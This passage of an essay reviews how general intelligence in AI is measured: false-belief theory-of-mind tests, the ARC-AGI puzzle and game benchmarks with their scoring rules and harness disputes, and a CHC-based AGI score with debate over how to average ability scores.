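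These adults presumably had a theory of mind. They may have skimmed the story, recognised a familiar plot or overlooked what the bag's transparency implied. A machine might fail the same story for equally ordinary reasons. Hu and colleagues add that text can mislead in a way that a puppet show doesn't. If a story mentions the label on a transparent bag, a reader may reasonably suppose that the label matters.

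But this is only a partial defense of the models, which did considerably worse than people on the altered stories, as Hu and colleagues note. Judging the models fairly requires a human control group, so that their drop in performance from the standard to the altered stories can be compared with people's.

### Do alterations still break newer models?

The ordinary stories no longer separate good models from bad ones. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, four reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before answering. All four got full marks on Sally-Anne stories. Only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on the harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes.

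Ullman's stories had been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones based on the same principles. The table shows davinci-003's errors next to the newer models' average scores, with two new stories for each alteration.

| Alteration | Davinci-003: probability of the wrong answer | Four reasoning models: average mark on new stories |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 95% | 94% |
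| The character can't make use of the label | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 94% |
| The character filled and labelled the container | 87% | 88% |
| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| Someone moves an object that is *on*, not *in*, a container | 97% | 0% |
| The character hears about the move | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | not tested |

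The newer models handled most of the alterations well, but none fully solved the two in which the character could see the moved object after returning to the room. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning summary, Claude classified this as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the scene. That may be part of it, but the models did well on the story about the transparent labelled container, which also depends on what somebody can see. Ullman tells the reader in that story that the contents are visible, but leaves the reader to infer it in his story about transparent boxes. If the new stories kept this difference, the failures look more like the missing inference that Pi and colleagues described. The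 answer "on the chest" is also not obviously wrong, since Adu might well head for the chest before looking around. De Haan and colleagues did not test a human control group on these stories, and they had only two stories of each kind. The models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

The same paper reports more worrying results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of Sally-Anne-like stories, some with false beliefs and some with true ones. OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, did nearly the opposite, with 38.5% and 80.5%. The o1-preview model was apparently too ready to assume that characters were mistaken, but it would have got a perfect score on a test made up only of false-belief stories.

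### One standard for children and machines

Kosinski argued from his first results that if models pass the tests psychologists use to show theory of mind in children, either the models have it too or the tests don't measure it. It seems arbitrary to accept a test for decades and reject it as soon as a machine passes it.

Kosinski defended the first option with a thought experiment. Every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced with a tiny room in which a clerk follows written rules, and the whole works exactly as before. Kosinski thinks this replica would still understand Chinese and have a theory of mind, although no single clerk does, so the ability must appear somewhere between one room and the full replica. If he is right, we can't deny that a language model has a theory of mind just because it is built from simple parts. But the argument doesn't show whether passing a false-belief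 test is a reliable sign that a particular model has one.

Ullman rejects the dilemma. He thinks the tests can be valid for children even if a machine passes them without having a theory of mind, because we know other things about children. A four-year-old has had far less input than a language model and hasn't read thousands of stories about Sally and Anne, and we have reason to think that children are built differently. Hu and colleagues make a similar point with the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

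How much a pass shows depends on how likely it would be without the ability being tested. A child who has never met the task is unlikely to pass without that ability. A model trained on the stories and the research papers about them is much more likely to, so its pass is weaker evidence. The same standard applies to children. If parents had drilled their daughter on hundreds of false-belief stories, a psychologist would discount her pass as well.

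Kosinski fairly answers part of this objection by noting that children also seem to develop theory of mind through stories and conversations about people who see things differently, so learning from stories can't disqualify a model by itself. The important question is whether the model learned something that carries over to new cases. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers do with animals.

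Some of that evidence comes from inside the models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They ran the models on pairs of closely matched prompts, copied the output of one small component at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that one group of components registers that a character's belief no longer matches the world, and a later group retrieves the answer.

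The first group does the same job when no mind is involved, such as when a photograph shows an object that has since moved, or when a Python program keeps an old copy of a list that has since changed. A signal taken from the photograph prompts shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from the belief prompts. The transfer to code was weaker, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the models also have some machinery specific to beliefs.

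This counts against the idea that these models just recite remembered stories. But it also suggests that a pass means something different for them than for people, whose brains have a region that responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. A child's pass is a reason to expect other kinds of social understanding, while a model's may be better evidence of how well it keeps track of outdated information in general, in which case the test lacks measurement invariance.

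### What would make a pass count

The first requirement is new stories, but new names and objects are not enough if the plot stays the same. GPT-5's answers to an unusual story in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrate the problem. Alice leaves her violin in one of four containers, and her sister moves it and then rearranges the containers. Research findings appeared in 46–62% of GPT-5's reasoning traces, such as the finding that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings typically come from stories with two containers. GPT-5 gave the original container 80–85%, compared with 59–71% for humans. New stories also don't stay new for long. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can keep updating a closed model on the items it failed, and Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably having spoiled his own items.

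Altered stories need to change the correct answer, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same one. Strachan and colleagues tested models on faux pas stories, in which a character says something hurtful without knowing the relevant facts. Lisa, for instance, tells her friend that the curtains are horrible, unaware that they are new. LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants at recognising that the speaker didn't know, while GPT-4 did worse than people. But "didn't know" was always the right answer. When the researchers added stories that implied the speaker did know, GPT-4 could tell them apart from neutral ones and LLaMA2-70B couldn't. The original scores had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-4 had lost marks on the original test because it kept replying that the story didn't give enough information. When asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew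 or didn't know, it got every item right.

The human control group should take the same items under the same conditions, which is harder than it sounds. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with 251 people in two repeated games against a computer opponent. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first, where an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In the second, a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents better than people did. But people had only three seconds for each choice in that game, while GPT-5 could reason at length, so part of its advantage may have come from having more time to think.

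Games like these also meet the last requirement, a change of format. Most research on theory of mind in machines has used false-belief tests, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). But a model that can say what somebody believes doesn't always act on it, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. In the inspection game, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people when it only had to choose a move, but matched them when the instructions made it predict the opponent's move first. A person who understood the opponent would hardly need to be told to do that.

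A model that passed under all these conditions would show that it can track beliefs about as reliably as people do. Passing is a reasonable requirement for AGI as usually defined, since a system that kept failing where the control group succeeded would clearly fall short. But passing can't be sufficient, because the test covers a single ability that most children have by the time they start school.

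## ARC-AGI: puzzles that test learning on the spot

False-belief stories and IQ items lose much of their value once a model has seen enough of them. The AI researcher François Chollet has tried to avoid this problem with ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which every puzzle has its own rule, so a system has to learn something new each time. Three versions have appeared since 2019. At first, ordinary people did far better than the best machines on each, but by November 2026 the best model scored over 95% on all three.

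### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers had been confusing intelligence with skill. Suppose two people get the same mark in a French exam, one after ten lessons and the other after ten years in Paris. They have the same skill, but the first is probably much better at learning languages. Skill is even weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at one task by building in the relevant knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. A chess program can therefore beat every human and still be unable to do anything else.

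Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Without its weights for different tasks and courses of training, his formula is roughly:

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it picks up in training. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training covered. A system does well if it handles very unfamiliar tasks with little practice and little built-in knowledge. The exact formula, like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it. Chollet also built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

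ARC-AGI's format draws heavily on matrix-reasoning tests such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes a patterned grid. Psychologists use these tests to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. But Raven's items reuse a small number of rules, and a programmer can write a routine for each one. Chollet gave every puzzle a different rule and asked the solver to draw the answer instead of choosing it from a list.

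The puzzles assume some knowledge. Research by Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists suggests that infants expect objects to hold together and persist, have a basic sense of geometry and number, and recognise that some things act on purpose. Chollet tried to require only this knowledge, which psychologists call core knowledge, so that a person's schooling or a model's reading would give little advantage.

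### A simple puzzle

In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Suppose the first pair starts with a green square outline on a black background and ends with the cells inside the outline turned yellow. The next pair has two green outlines, one complete and one with a gap in its top edge, and only the complete one turns yellow inside. The solver then gets a new grid with four green outlines of different shapes, two of which have gaps.

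After the first example, the rule could be to colour any black cell that has green to its left and right. The second example rules this out, because some cells inside the broken outline have green on both sides but stay black. The remaining obvious rule is to fill closed shapes, so the solver should fill two of the four shapes. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be correct.

A programmer could easily write a routine for filling closed shapes, but it would be useless for a puzzle about sorting objects by size. This makes the "big switch" much harder to build than for IQ tests. The puzzles aren't quite the same for people and machines, though, because a person sees a picture, while a language model usually receives rows of numbers, each standing for a colour.

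### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

People find these puzzles manageable but not trivial. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts by over 1,700 people on all 800 public puzzles. On average, people solved about 76% of the 400 training puzzles and 64% of the 400 evaluation puzzles.

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. Chollet argued that they did poorly because a language model stores millions of small programs and fetches whichever one fits the prompt, but can't assemble a new program for a new task.

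In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet, who co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize to run the tests, analysed the result in its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, and thought it worked by searching through possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle. It was not yet efficient. The lower score cost about $26 a puzzle and the higher one about $4,560, while ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles.

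Chollet didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. According to the same report, a large combination of competition programs that use little computing power could also score 81%. I think this is a stronger reason not to treat a high score as sufficient, since nobody would call that combination generally intelligent.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the training data

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required longer chains of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The average person scored 60%, while the released version of o3, which differed from the one Chollet had analysed, scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's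 Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

The designers suspect that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company could do this without seeing the private test. The company would ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, have the model solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, few of the test's rules would still be new to the model.

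Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code. Its training data almost certainly included many ARC puzzles. But the public puzzles use the same code, so this doesn't show that the data included the private ones, or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

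A result from the 2026 competition suggests that practice can raise scores a lot. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is about twelve times o3's score, though the model is a tiny fraction of the size of a modern chatbot. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but the gap is far too large to reflect a difference in general intelligence.

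### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what winning involves. The player has to find that out by experiment, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

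In one game, the player controls a paint container. One key rotates it, another dips or pours the paint, and the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top-left corner. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but never worked out that it should turn the container to match the pattern. It scored 0%, while eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished it.

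ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found two other common failures. Models often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. They also sometimes completed a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character, but the same mistake left it stuck on the next level.

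### The scoring rule and the human baseline

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline for that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that completes three levels with twice the baseline number of actions gets 6/15 of 25%, or 10%. The overall score is the average across games and can't exceed 100%. (In an official run, the model that needed 100 actions would actually get nothing, because ARC Prize stops each level at five times the human count.)

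To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, once each and without practice, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level was originally the second-lowest number of actions anyone took to complete it, but ARC Prize later changed it to the median among those who completed the level. Under the original, stricter baseline, one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that even very good players would miss.

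ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The comparison annoyed several readers, and *momom2's Shortform* called it "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to get the result they wanted. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the 0.26% is an average that also penalises wasted moves. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts by people, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

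*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, had made a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-2. It pointed out that an AI system could far exceed typical human performance before reaching 100%, and questioned whether two solvers out of nine were enough to validate a puzzle.

The two-person rule shows, as the designers intended, that a game is solvable without special training. They squared the efficiency so that trying everything would score poorly. The winner of a 2025 preview competition had scored 12.58% largely by predicting which actions would change the screen and trying as many of them as possible. Without the square, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks.

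The critics are right that 100% and 0.26% aren't directly comparable, but the scoring rule didn't create the gap. Under the paper's rules, a model earns at least 4% for any level it finishes before the cut-off, and at least 4% for any game it finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release, scored 0.50% overall, so it can't have finished more than an eighth of the games. People finished 42% of the public games they tried, although those are easier. momom2 also complained that the test can't measure superhuman performance, which is true of the overall score because ARC Prize capped it to stop a single shortcut from distorting the average.

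### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that feeds the model the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, it keeps the model's reply but discards its private reasoning, so the model has only a record of the game and its earlier replies when it chooses the next move. OpenAI also found that when the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. The provider's adapter preserves the private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI uses both features in its own products.

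OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features turned on, while producing a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, for different amounts of reasoning:

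| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest. Using the adapter also cost less at every setting (about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort), presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before every move.

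Both numbers are legitimate because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions and tests whether a model can choose for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with this setup. The adapter shows what the model can do with the memory its developers designed it to use. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the participants in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

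A harness can also give a model too much help. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one variant of a game, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize built a harness with as much human knowledge as possible, which scored 95.3% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Much of the intelligence behind such results comes from the programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet therefore objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's adapter is acceptable by that standard.

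Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. The designers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

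Astra's notes suggest it understood the rules and wasn't just trying moves. It invented a shorthand for each game and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, changes to two coloured mechanisms.

But the score measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. It counts moves in the game, and a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Astra's best run cost an average of about $340 a game over 55 semi-private games, compared with roughly $13 for a human participant before bonuses. The score also leaves out what Astra learned in training, although experience is in the denominator of Chollet's formula. ARC Prize deals with this by making the games unlike existing ones and the private games unlike the public ones. If that worked, Astra's training could help it only in the general way that a person's earlier life helps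 them. Practice on imitation games could still have given it an advantage, which the designers suspect happened with earlier versions of the test.

Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. The order of the Claude and GPT models depends on the harness, since Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%.

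Much smaller systems can also do well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open-weight model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The design is clever, but the official leaderboard tries to exclude this sort of help.

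### What a fail and a pass show

ARC Prize has treated passing its tests as necessary but not sufficient for AGI. When it released the human data for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But it said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it didn't call Astra AGI despite public claims that Astra was.

A failure shows a lack of ability only if the test conditions are fair. On the public games, changing two settings closed almost three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's score and OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. ARC Prize had earlier criticised GPT-5.5 for finding the right idea about a game and then failing to commit to it. That may have been a real weakness, but one would also expect this behaviour from a model that lost its reasoning after every move.

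Passing ARC-AGI-2 was clearly not enough to show general intelligence. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on it, well above the average person, but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Both models were good at one kind of unfamiliar problem and much worse at another. ARC-AGI-3 is also narrow. Its games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and they don't test language, social understanding or work that lasts for weeks.

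In his analysis of o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. This criterion doesn't rely on any single test, but it has the same difficulty as the Piaget-MacGyver Room, because somebody might still find such a task however many times designers have failed to. The criterion also depends on what counts as easy. Only two of the fourteen people who tried one of the public games finished it.

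The next version may not fit this criterion. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas. Most people rarely do that, and if ordinary people fail the test, a machine's failure won't show that it falls short of them.

Chollet's criterion is more useful when treated as a matter of degree, because we can compare how long each new test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model scored above 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most fifteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the change, but tasks that ordinary people can do and the best models can't are evidently becoming harder to find.

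## An AGI score built on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities

ARC-AGI mainly tests how well a system solves unfamiliar problems. A broader approach is to list the main human mental abilities and test a machine on all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most of the major IQ tests. Systems are scored from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

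### How test scores led to the theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably better than average at completing number series, though neither skill obviously helps with the other. Researchers have since found this pattern across many populations and kinds of test, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

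Spearman's explanation was that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to every test. In its simplest form, the idea is:

$$x_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, in standard deviations from the average, and $g_i$ is that person's level on the general factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between the test and the factor, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else, such as luck and skills specific to that test. If $e_{ij}$ is uncorrelated across tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a number series test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations.

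One factor usually can't explain all the correlations between tests. Suppose vocabulary and general knowledge both have loadings of 0.8 on *g*, which predicts a correlation of 0.64, but the actual correlation is 0.75. The two tests must have something in common besides *g*, perhaps because people who read a lot do better on both. When several tests cluster like this, psychologists add a broad ability to explain it. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people acquire through learning, and John Horn later extended the list. In 1993 John Carroll published a large survey of factor studies that arranged the results in three levels. It put *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom.

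The broad abilities change differently with age, which is separate evidence that they are distinct. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak of processing speed at about 18 or 19, while crystallised knowledge can keep growing well into old age.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores, meaning the differences between people, that the factor accounts for. Krakauer reports that *g* accounts on average for 40–60% of the variance in a set of tests. It also predicts educational attainment and performance at work. But psychologists disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or just a summary of the correlations. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor would appear even if each test drew on a different sample of many small mental processes, because the samples would overlap.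 Similarly, running and swimming ability are correlated partly because both need good lungs, and the correlation can be explained without a single "athletic energy".

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. They left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's sensors and limbs. Kevin McGrew, a co-author, is one of the main developers of CHC theory.

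| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a card-sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
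| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after a rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
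| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%, a figure that some of its critics still use.

Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for discovering rules, two for deduction, two for theory of mind, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. The false-belief stories that Kosinski gave to language models would therefore account for only 2% of the total score. A simple reaction-time test is worth one point, the same as planning.

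The tasks describe what to test rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This is a sensible defence against contamination, and Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them. But the score then depends partly on judgement, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals.

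GPT-5's scores were very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and keep them. It could use information from the current conversation but could not reliably recall a conversation from last week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of amnesia and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to AGI.

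Hendrycks and colleagues define their framework through tasks, which is in some tension with how they treat workarounds. Developers often give a model a very long context, so that it can reread everything relevant, or a search tool that finds old documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that hide the missing ability, and argue that rereading takes too much computation and becomes unreliable when a task depends on weeks of experience. That may be true, but a system that reliably recalled last week's grocery list by looking in a file would still have done the task, much as people with poor memories use diaries. If the workaround fails on longer tasks, a grader should be able to find that out by testing longer tasks, without disqualifying the file in advance.

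Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is badly out of date as a measure of the best AI systems. GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning, two for discovering rules and one for adapting to feedback. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 from feedback alone and usually needed fewer moves than people did. It also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, according to results collected by AGI Society. Many of the other abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence remain untested in Astra, and good results on games and computer tasks don't show how many of the ten points for long-term memory it would get.

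### Which average to use

Adding ten equally weighted scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 90%. Reynolds (2025) objected in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that cannot retain new information could hardly count as generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere.

The geometric mean is much stricter. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the same nearly perfect system's result to 0%.

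Both belong to a family of averages that Fourati (2025) used in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how much a high score can offset a low one. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls further the result approaches the lowest score. Scores of 90% and 10%, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%.

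Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, averaged the results for every value of $p$ from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. This "coherence" score was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%. By the same formula, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get about 38%.

The measure is very sensitive to zeros. If GPT-5 had scored 5% on long-term memory storage instead of 0%, its coherence score would have been about 45%, but its arithmetic mean would have risen by only half a point. A grader could therefore almost double the coherence score by adding a few easier memory questions. Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth so that the formula works for negative values of $p$. The paper reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 only because of this floor, since the true value is zero.

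Fourati supports the stricter measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But there is no reason to expect percentages on such different tests to agree. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 the following year, which does not show that its abilities had become almost perfectly balanced.

Whether strengths should make up for weaknesses depends on which ability is weak. A deaf mathematician would score close to zero on auditory processing, so the geometric mean of their ten scores would also be close to zero, which is absurd as a measure of general intelligence. The arithmetic mean could reach about 90%, which seems much closer to the truth. But losing the ability to form new memories would be far more disabling than losing hearing, because so many tasks depend on memory. An average that gives the ten abilities equal weight can't reflect this difference.

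Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory. They call their weights one of many reasonable choices and advise reporting the whole profile along with the total, though people were always likely to quote the total more widely than the profile.

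Even the simple total depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (2026), Reynolds notes that putting two scores on a common scale doesn't make a five-point gain on one equal to a five-point gain on the other. Equal weights also don't guarantee that each ability has equal influence on a ranking. If every model scores between 95% and 100% on general knowledge but vision scores range from 0 to 100%, the ranking will depend mostly on vision.

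The dispute about averages concerns how close a system is to AGI. It doesn't affect the threshold, because a system can score 100% only by getting full marks on all ten abilities, and then every average is 100%.

### A theory about differences between people

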